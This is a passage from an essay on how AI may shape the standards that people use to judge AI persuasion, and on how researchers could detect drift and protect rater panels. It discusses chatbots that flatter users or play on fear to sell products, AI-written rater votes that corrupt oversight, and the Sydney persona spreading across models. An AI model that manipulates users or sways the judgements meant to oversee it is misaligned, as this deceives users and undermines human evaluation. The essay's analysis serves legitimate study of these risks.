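In Williams's example, somebody teaches people to accept the system. The social theorist Jon Elster described how people can come to accept their situation without being taught. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1982) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls wants like the fox's adaptive preferences. Wanting what you can't have is unpleasant, so people come to want it less, which relieves the discomfort. Rulers may benefit when their subjects want little, but they needn't have planned it.

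The same thing could happen with persuasion. If every bank, shop and clinic used a chatbot that played on people's fears, customers would find it tiring to keep minding. They might come to find the practice acceptable even though no chatbot had ever argued for it.

Adaptation can look like learning. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have discovered what city life offers, or may just have resigned himself to it. If he moves back to the countryside, his new preference will normally last if he learned something and reverse if he only adapted. Elster notes that a lasting preference isn't conclusive evidence of learning, because addiction can be irreversible too. Where people have learned from experience, Elster gives more weight to those who know both alternatives. For chatbots, that would favour people who have spent time with both blunt and flattering ones.

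He also tentatively suggests looking for rankings that have reversed. A fox who has given up on grapes has no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. Similarly, a bank customer might like plain information best, a friendly sales pitch less and a frightening one least, before the bank stops offering plain information. If she becomes indifferent between plain information and the friendly pitch, she may simply have accepted the situation. If she now prefers the frightening pitch to plain information, her preferences have probably adapted to what the bank offers, unless she has learned something new about the choice.

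Elster argued that the Industrial Revolution may have left people more frustrated because they began to want more, and that this could still have been an improvement because the new wants were more truly their own. His argument makes changes in approval of chatbots hard to interpret. Approval might fall because people have stopped resigning themselves to being manipulated, or rise because they have become resigned to it.

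We can't always tell from the preferences themselves which has happened, so "ethics needs history", as he put it. He could list several ways wants go wrong, but he admitted he had no general test to show that a want is autonomous.

### Revising standards from within

If nobody's standards are free of outside influence, critics of AI have to rely on influenced standards too. Many philosophers think this is normal and that people can still improve their standards by checking them against each other. A person starts from judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that fit them, and adjusts either until the two agree. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

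Suppose a woman enjoys it when her chatbot praises everything she writes, but despises a colleague who praises everything the boss says. She notices that both violate the principle that praise should depend on merit. She can think less of the chatbot, think better of the colleague, or find a relevant difference between them. Whatever she decides, she has compared a judgement that AI influenced with one that AI probably didn't.

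This makes population-level circularity less hopeless than its definition suggests. AI could influence every person without influencing every standard that each person holds.

The method can still produce a consistent set of mistakes. The philosopher Norman Daniels required the background theories that support a principle to rest on separate judgements, so that the same opinion doesn't count twice. Suppose a chatbot has made someone comfortable with flattery and has also persuaded them that compliments never harm adults. The attitude and the belief fit together, but their fit does little to support either, because both came from the same chatbot.

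Rawls also allowed people to set aside judgements they make with hesitation. Knight describes the objection that someone with far-right commitments might still feel a faint attraction to equality, and would discard it under this rule before it could do any good. The rule could be just as harmful here. If a year with a flattering chatbot has reduced someone's dislike of flattery to a vague unease, that unease may be all that remains of their earlier standard, and they would set it aside because it is hesitant.

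Defenders of reflective equilibrium can fairly reply to worries about bias that the process can take facts about bias into account. Someone who reads that using chatbots makes people more lenient can trust their own leniency less. But this only works if people see the evidence and still hold some standard that makes them care about it.

### What separates harmless from damaging dependence

These debates suggest several things to check about an influence on people's standards, including whether somebody selected it because it wins approval. Zinke observes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference so that the two match. A restaurant that keeps its most popular dishes mostly has to cook well, because it can't do much to change its customers' tastes. But training a chatbot on approval may produce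 one that treats people better or, as with Bob, one that makes them easier to please.

Zinke adds that changing a preference sometimes seems right, so a change of standards isn't damaging in itself. By Williams's test, if people would keep their approval after learning how it arose, the influence at least didn't depend on their ignorance. But the test is much less informative once an influence is so thorough that people approve of having been influenced.

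It also matters whether the influence came through reasons that people could examine. A friend who thinks a charity's letter is misleading can point to the misleading sentence. The autocomplete program worked differently, since even people who rejected all its suggestions moved towards its position. A chatbot that offers reasons doesn't necessarily meet this test, because people can rarely check them during a short conversation, and the more persuasive models in the British experiments were also less accurate.

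The last thing to check is whether one source reaches everyone. Wide reach leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake, though it doesn't make the influence on any one person worse.

Selection for approval seems the most serious of these, because it can make approval likely whether or not the influence is fair. Reach mainly determines how hard a mistake would be to discover. The next table applies all four checks to three typical cases, and its answers are judgements, not research findings.

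| | National literacy campaign | Advertising aimed at children | Chatbot that makes users tolerate flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did someone select it because it wins approval? | Mostly not | Yes, through sales | Probably, through ratings |
| Would approval survive learning how it arose? | Almost certainly | Young children can't do the test | Unclear |
| Did it come through reasons people can examine? | Partly, and it helps them examine more | Rarely | No |
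| Does one source reach everyone? | Often | No, but the sources share an interest | A few similar sources |

People who learn to read as adults through a literacy campaign are usually glad they did, and the campaign produced much of that gladness. Their approval still deserves a lot of weight, because they have lived both with and without reading and can now read pamphlets that attack the government that taught them. But if their textbook also praised the president on every page, any admiration for him that came from it deserves much less weight. The checks therefore apply to each standard separately, and the same campaign can pass them for one and fail them for another.

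A five-year-old may love a cereal advert with a cartoon rabbit, but the company runs it to sell cereal. Hayek's point about competition helps only a little here. Rival companies push children towards different cereals, so their efforts partly cancel out. But none of them gains by teaching children to want less sugar, so the push towards sugar doesn't cancel. The same could be true of competing chatbot companies if each gains when users come to enjoy flattery. Adults, who aren't the target of children's advertising, can decide what to allow, but there may be no such group for chatbots that everyone uses.

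A man might wince when his new chatbot calls his question brilliant, but a year later no longer notice the praise and find plain answers rude. Nobody gave him a reason to change his mind, so his approval is weak evidence that the flattery is harmless. The change in his reaction isn't evidence of harm either, since he may have been too prickly at first. We would learn more by checking whether he now overestimates his business plans than by asking how he feels about the compliments.

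It isn't certain that training would favour this chatbot, since the preference model that Anthropic's researchers tested showed little preference for disempowering answers.

### Schools, churches and broadcasting

Someone could accept all this and still think AI is nothing new. Schools take in nearly every child for about a decade and teach many of the standards that adults later use to judge schools. In much of medieval Europe, the church taught almost everyone what counted as sin and who had the authority to say so. Twentieth-century broadcasters spoke to whole nations at once and often chose programmes for their popularity. AI's measured effects on opinion are small compared with the effects of any of these.

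People also used the standards they had learned from these institutions to criticise them. Protestant reformers used the Bible against the church that had taught them to revere it. If approving of something counts for nothing whenever that thing helped to shape the approval, then hardly anyone has ever validly approved of their school, religion or country, which is hard to believe. Williams himself thought that our political convictions are largely products of history, and that this is no reason to give them up.

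The comparison may even favour AI. A chatbot will usually list the objections to chatbot flattery if asked, whereas medieval priests did not generally offer the best arguments for heresy on request.

This is a good argument against requiring complete independence, but it doesn't show that approval of these institutions was good evidence about them at the time. Almost universal acceptance of the medieval church was very weak evidence that it deserved acceptance. Williams also remarks that criticism often begins with an influence from outside a society that had been relatively closed. So the historical cases support some optimism that people can correct standards shaped by what they judge, as long as other sources of criticism remain.

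Differences of degree can also be decisive. Hayek's defence of advertising would have been weaker if producers had come close to determining what people want. In the lock-in model, a small increase in how much people and the AI trust each other can make a society preserve its errors instead of correcting them.

AI also differs in that its users have less in common to criticise. Each person has a different conversation with a chatbot in private, while a congregation hears one sermon and can argue about it on the way home. This difference isn't absolute, because people share what chatbots tell them, and priests heard confessions in private.

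The clearest difference is that language models also take part in the judging. Schools taught their future inspectors, and broadcasters influenced the people who answered audience surveys, but neither normally wrote the inspectors' reports or filled in the surveys. Language models already write some crowd workers' answers, suggest labels to others and score conversations for manipulation. A panel could therefore approve of an AI's conduct partly because AI had produced some of the votes, even if no panel member's standards had changed.

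## Can independent judgement persist, and how could anyone tell?

Researchers usually measure how something affects people by comparing those who have been exposed to it with those who haven't. People who haven't been exposed to AI are getting hard to find. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey of Prolific workers in which 897 participants used at least one generative AI tool and 63 used none.

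### The missing control group

Those 63 people would make a poor unexposed baseline, because people who avoid AI differ from those who use it. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), nearly 60% of the 373 non-users avoided chatbots by preference or because they saw no use for them. The others didn't know chatbots existed or couldn't use them. Someone who avoids chatbots because she distrusts them will probably judge a chatbot's sales pitch harshly, and might well have done so in 2021 too. Comparing her with a regular user would exaggerate how lenient AI has made people.

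AI also reaches people who never use it. They read adverts and news that AI helped to write, and they talk to friends who use it. Experimenters call this contamination. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee who shares AI-written templates with colleagues in the control group, so that they do better without using AI themselves. Contamination makes an effect look smaller than it is:

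measured difference = effect on users × (1 − share of the effect that reaches non-users).

Suppose AI has made its users ten percentage points more likely to accept emotional sales pitches, and 60% of that change has spread to non-users. The two groups then differ by only four points. If the whole change has spread, they don't differ at all, and a researcher comparing them would see the same result as if AI had no effect.

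Nobody has measured how much of a change in norms spreads this way. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a medical trial, found no sign of spreading. Patients without a chatbot fared about the same whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had one. But doctors may have talked to one another, which would have hidden an effect, and norms have far longer to spread than a trial lasts.

Researchers could exclude everyone who has had contact with AI users, but the people left would be unusual judges of what society accepts. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) took this approach with academics, removing from the comparison group anyone connected to an author who wrote with AI. Those who remained were probably less well connected in general.

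### Four ways to look for drift

Researchers can still look for changes in norms without an untouched group, but each method depends on an assumption that they can't fully check.

| Design | What it compares | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-rating an archive | Old and new verdicts on cases that people first judged before 2022 | Causes other than AI moved these norms as much as they moved some comparison norms |
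| Random periods without AI | People who stop using AI and people who carry on | Standards recover within the period |
| Differences between places | Places where AI spread early, or where a government banned a service, and other places | The places would otherwise have changed alike |
| Communities with little use | Changes in their verdicts and in everyone else's | AI hasn't reached them indirectly, and they would otherwise have changed like everyone else |

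A recent experiment shows that people will stop using AI for a while if someone pays them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The experiment ran between May and July 2026, and a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment. The experiment didn't cover norms, but researchers could add questions about persuasion to the same design.

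The practical difficulties would be the same. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the experiment, 81% fully complied. 86% of the two-week group stayed until the last survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in ways that random assignment was supposed to prevent. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people who would always refuse that offer may be those AI has influenced most.

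A harder problem is that standards may not recover in 14 days. If someone has spent three years getting used to flattery, two weeks without it may not change their standards. Both groups would then give the same verdicts, and the experiment couldn't distinguish a lasting influence from no influence. Participants also still live among AI users. Some of those in Zhao and colleagues' experiment asked friends or relatives questions they would normally have asked a chatbot, and those friends or relatives may well have learned the answer from one.

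A positive result would be much easier to interpret. If two weeks without AI made people stricter about emotional sales pitches, their everyday use of it had probably been making them more lenient.

Bans take AI away from people who did not volunteer to give it up. On 31 March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal before and after the ban, though it warns that the countries' developers may differ. But the interruption was too short to study norms. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the effect on less experienced developers peaked two days after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes the brief fall in output to Italians searching for ways around the block, which they found.

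Slower differences in chatbot use, such as those between a region where most people used chatbots by 2024 and one where most didn't, would give norms time to change. But other things would also change over that time, which would make the effect of chatbots hard to isolate.

Members of religious communities that avoid the internet altogether may be the closest we have to judges uninfluenced by AI. But they probably disagreed with their neighbours about advertising and flattery long before ChatGPT, so if they condemn more persuasion than other people today, that is only weak evidence of AI's influence. Researchers would also need both groups' judgements from before 2022 to see which group has changed.

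### Re-rating old cases

Archived verdicts from 2021 come from raters who had not been exposed to ChatGPT, so researchers who use them do not need to find unexposed people today. They can show the same cases to new raters and compare the verdicts.

School testing programmes have done this for years. NCES, the US education department's statistics agency, has its current markers re-mark pupils' answers from an earlier assessment to check whether marking has become stricter or more lenient. In an international test of maths and science, new marks for nine- and ten-year-olds' maths answers matched the old ones 97% of the time on average, according to the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items*.

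Large groups of people can keep a standard steady for years, partly because trainers teach every new marker the same scoring guide. To find out whether norms of persuasion have changed, researchers would have to skip this training, because it would teach new raters to agree with the old ones.

Here is an invented example. In 2021, 62% of a panel called a set of persuasion attempts unacceptable. In 2026, a similar panel sees the same set with the same instructions, and 51% call it unacceptable. That is a fall of 11 points, but people may have become more relaxed about all sorts of things since 2021. So the researchers also re-rate some norms that AI hardly touches, such as whether it is wrong to jump a queue. Condemnation of those acts fell from 58% to 54%, or by 4 points. The estimate of AI's effect is

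(62 − 51) − (58 − 54) = 7 points.

The 7 points are an estimate of AI's effect only if norms about queues are a fair comparison. If years of scam calls and influencer marketing would have lowered condemnation of the persuasion attempts by 9 points without AI, AI's effect would be 2 points. If instead AI caused 3 of the 4 points of change in the queue norms, other causes would account for only 1 point, and AI's effect on the persuasion norms would be 10 points.

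It is hard to choose comparison norms that avoid both errors. Norms about human salespeople probably respond to the same social changes as norms about chatbots, but AI may have influenced them too. AI has probably had less effect on norms about queues, but so have other influences on persuasion norms, such as scam calls. Researchers could use several comparisons and check whether each one changed along with the persuasion norms before 2022, as the podcast study did with its donor words.

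The size of the 2021 panel also limits what anyone can learn. With 500 different people in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error on the 7 points is about 8.7 points, so the true figure could be zero. Hiring more raters in 2026 could reduce the margin only to about 6 points, however many were hired, because nobody can add raters to the 2021 panel.

Smaller mistakes could produce a false result as well:

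- The procedure may have changed. Markers' agreement on American writing tests differed significantly between 2002 and 2007, and NCES attributes this mainly to a switch from discussing answers in pairs or groups to marking them alone.
- The new raters may be different kinds of people. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that people over 60 tend to see more offence in comments than middle-aged people do, and that Black raters see more than other groups. Old and new panels therefore need the same mix.
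- The choice of cases can mislead. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that standard statistics for comparing old and new marks can go badly wrong depending on how researchers design the re-marking. For example, if they pick only the cases that the old panel condemned most, some of those will have scored high by chance, and the new panel will look more lenient even if nothing has changed.

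The new panel would also have to work under supervision, because delegated rating could produce the 7 points without any change in standards.

Even a clear result would not establish its cause. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) points out that the same person may rate the same comment differently years later because their beliefs have developed. People change their minds about persuasion for many reasons, and comparison norms rule out only those common to both sets of norms.

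No published study appears to have re-rated persuasion in this way. Research groups that hold suitable ratings from before 2022 could make such a study possible by keeping the individual verdicts, the exact instructions and the raters' ages and backgrounds, since averages alone wouldn't allow a proper comparison. Verdicts from people who have used AI very little would be an imperfect baseline, but they would be cheap to collect now, and there will be fewer such people every year.

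### The case for pessimism

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans could lose influence over their culture without a sudden AI takeover. It treats ideas and practices as competitors that spread when people adopt them. Until now, they have all needed people to adopt them and pass them on. This gave useful practices an advantage and limited the damage from harmful ones, because a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Critics, teachers and moderators could also steer culture deliberately.

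AI could weaken these limits because it can take over human roles in creating, passing on and selecting ideas. A practice could then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, even if it does people no good. AI may also speed up cultural change. Societies need time to develop "cultural antibodies" against new risks, as they did with spam email, but AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise the old ones.

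People who avoid AI could serve as independent judges, but avoiding it may also get harder. If friends, shops and public offices all communicate through AI, a person who refuses to use it loses touch with them.

This argument is about what could happen, and most of its support comes from history and analogy. The closest thing to direct evidence is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, news outlets reported them, and this material entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. A pattern that began in one AI system can therefore pass through human culture into others, though *Gradual Disempowerment* says Sydney did little harm.

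The argument also holds only if AI replaces people rather than just helping them. As long as customers can share their experiences of a pushy insurance chatbot and switch to another company, humans still do much of the selecting. The worry about speed applies even if AI only helps people. Shoppers took years to grow suspicious of hotel websites that always show "only two rooms left", and they might never catch up with a chatbot that invents a new approach for each of them.

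### The case for optimism

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that people are much harder to influence than this suggests. In his account, communication could evolve only if listeners benefited from it on average, because otherwise they would have stopped listening. So people developed what he calls open vigilance. They check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the argument is good, and whether the speaker is competent and means well. When they can't check, they mostly keep the opinion they have. On this view, the usual mistake is to reject good information, and attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail.

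If Mercier is right, norms of persuasion should be fairly safe, since people who distrust a source won't adopt its standards. He was not worried about language models in particular, although he said he knew little about them. There is already more to read than anyone has attention for, so a machine that writes a thousand more articles doesn't get them read. The deciding factor is who vouches for a claim and loses their reputation if it is false. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* makes the related point that newspapers can check claims for readers who have no time to.

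Mercier also described how conversation can change minds on a large scale. Views on gay marriage changed because people talked about it for years with relatives, friends and colleagues whom they had no reason to distrust, and who could answer objections and share their experiences. He found it hard to imagine how anyone could scale up such conversations.

Chatbots may now do that. People give them attention willingly, often about personal matters, and a chatbot can answer every objection. Chatbots could therefore persuade people even if Mercier is right about why articles and adverts fail to. The experiments described earlier also suggest this, since conversations changed people's opinions more than a written message did, although most of the effect faded.

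His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised another difficulty. Vigilance depends on comparing new claims with old beliefs, and a child born today will form their first beliefs in a world full of AI. Mercier replied that people have long known how to fake photographs, yet readers still trust the pictures in a good newspaper. That is a reasonable answer about facts, because a newspaper caught printing fakes would damage its reputation, but it is less clear who would suffer the same damage for teaching a child that flattery is normal.

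### Deference, within limits

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how vigilant people are about moral advice. Their British participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding it would fetch $300 online.

In one experiment, 490 people asked an AI adviser about other problems before seeing advice on a dilemma. Half got useless replies, such as a suggestion of daily interpretive dance for someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work, and they rated the adviser as poor. But the sensible-sounding advice everyone then saw on the dilemma changed both groups' answers to it by a similar amount.

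In another experiment, with 663 people, the adviser always recommended the selfish option. Some participants saw good reasons, some saw a bare recommendation with a summary of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. On a 100-point scale, the bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, good reasons worked no better, and absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way.

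Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough and then defer to it. This supports Mercier in part, because people did reject nonsense. But Mercier's view also predicts that the adviser's bad record would make people more careful and that advice with good reasons would sway them more than advice with none, and neither happened. A chatbot that calls an appeal to fear "just being caring" would probably pass such a light check. But the experiments covered single pieces of advice on dilemmas where many people could go either way, so they don't show that anyone would give up a firm conviction so easily.

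### When people influence one another

Independent judgement doesn't require people to judge in isolation. Experiments on group estimates suggest that what matters is how the influence flows.

Lorenz and colleagues, in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), asked 144 students to estimate facts such as crime figures several times. The students who could see other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. A rater panel that behaved this way would look more reliable without being more accurate.

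Becker and colleagues reported a better result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). When everyone had the same number of contacts, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate, because people with good estimates tended to change them less. In groups where everyone could see one central person, the average moved towards that person's estimate, so it improved only if that was the right direction.

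A chatbot that everyone consults resembles the central person, while a society where people mostly argue with one another resembles the groups that improved.

*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), by Navajas and colleagues, suggests a way to organise a panel. An audience of 5,180 people first answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. Averaging the answers of just four groups was more accurate than averaging everyone's original answers. Discussion helped people correct one another, and keeping the groups separate stopped one group's mistake from spreading to the others.

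All three experiments used questions with known answers. There is no known answer to whether a sales pitch is fair, so people who judge it well may have no reason to feel more confident than those who judge it badly. If all five members of a group have absorbed the same lenient standard, none of them is likely to correct the others.

### What could protect the verdict

The table shows which of the three routes into a rating each safeguard blocks.

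| Safeguard | Delegated rating | Assisted rating | Shaped standards | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised panel without AI | Blocks it | Blocks it | No effect | Rooms, staff and travel |
| The same, after weeks without AI | Blocks it | Blocks it | Unknown | Payments to raters |
| Deliberative assembly in person | Blocks it | Blocks it if organisers keep AI out | May reduce them | Days of many people's time |
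| Training on pre-2022 verdicts | No effect | No effect | Reduces them | Preserves old mistakes |
| Several different AI systems | No effect | Reduces shared error if the systems differ | Little effect | Low |
| Labels on AI content | No effect | Little effect | No sign of an effect | Low |
| Criteria that don't rest on approval | Bypass it | Bypass it | Mostly bypass them | Investigation, and some manipulation escapes |

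A supervised panel is the most reliable way to make sure raters do their own work. They come to a room, hand in their phones and judge what they read. But supervision doesn't change standards that AI has already shaped.

Asking raters to give up AI beforehand might help, and it wouldn't be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues' participants could earn about $102 each for going two weeks without AI and completing all the surveys. At that rate, paying 100 raters would cost around $10,000. Paying them for a year without AI would cost over $200,000 at the same weekly rate, and most people would probably ask for more. Nobody knows whether either period would be long enough to restore independent judgement.

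In **deliberative assemblies**, a cross-section of the public hears evidence and argues before deciding. Assemblies could counter standards shaped by AI because members have to give reasons to people who may not share their standards. Someone who has stopped noticing flattery may hear from a person who still hates it. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues report on more than 500 American voters who met for a long weekend. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on policy. This shows that discussion can change entrenched opinions, but not that it can undo AI's influence.

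Whoever writes an assembly's briefing papers and invites its speakers also has power over the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly warns that asking governments to protect culture from AI would give them more control over what citizens think. An organiser who used a chatbot to prepare the briefing would bring AI's influence back in before anybody spoke. Assemblies are also too slow and costly to judge thousands of conversations. They would be better used to settle a few general rules that supervised raters could apply, such as whether a sales chatbot may express worry about a customer.

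Raters could also train on old cases with their pre-2022 verdicts, as school markers train on a scoring guide. This would counteract drift directly, but it would counteract moral progress equally. If people in 2021 tolerated a trick that they later had good reason to condemn, the training would teach raters to tolerate it again.

Using several AI systems for suggestions helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.6, a figure invented for illustration. By the earlier formula for the effective number of raters, five models are then equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar slants in different companies' models, which is discouraging. A developer could look for models that disagree about persuasion specifically, but disagreement alone doesn't show that any of them is right.

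Labels that identify AI content are popular with lawmakers and cost little. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100.

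Messages with the AI label were 0.1 points more persuasive than those without a label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. The label may have had a small effect, but it didn't remove most of the persuasion. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The experiment took place in 2024 and covered issues on which few people have strong views, and people may react differently to labels now. Labels could still help researchers, who need to know how much AI text people read before they can estimate its effects on them.

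### Criteria that don't ask for approval

An auditor could find some faults in persuasion even if every rater had come to like the tactic. The auditor could check whether a claim is false, whether a company concealed something relevant, and whether people ended up worse off.

In the travel website example, the auditor compares the insurance chatbot's claims about foreign hospital bills with real prices. She reads its instructions to see whether the company told it to play on fear, and checks whether the chatbot disclosed the commission. Finally, the company shows a randomly chosen half of its customers a plain offer and the other half the version that plays on fear. If the second version leads more people to buy cover that their bank card already includes, it has cost them money for nothing, however much they liked the chatbot.

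A rule against falsehood can limit harm, as it did in Costello and colleagues' experiments with conspiracy theories. But applying such criteria requires an investigator with access to a company's instructions and sales records. If an auditor leaves the checking to a language model, the problem of assisted rating returns.

These criteria miss manipulation that is truthful, open and too slight to do measurable harm. A chatbot can frighten a customer with accurate figures. People also have to decide what counts as harm, and AI could influence that decision. Losing money is clearly harmful, but it is much less obvious that needing a chatbot's praise every day is, and people who have got used to it may say it isn't.

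The same checks can also help identify good judges, even if the developer doesn't know how much AI they have used. A developer could add 100 messages that each contain a proven lie or a concealed commission to the set a panel reviews, and give the raters the information they need to discover it. If the panel approves 5 of them, its approval of other messages deserves some trust, but if it approves 60, its approval means little.

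A panel could catch the planted lies and still miss appeals to fear, because the planted messages can include only faults that someone can prove. The developer could broaden the test by adding cases that the 2021 panel condemned almost unanimously. If today's raters catch the lies but accept those cases, either their standards have slipped or they have learned something that the 2021 panel didn't know. The developer would then have to ask them why they accepted the cases.
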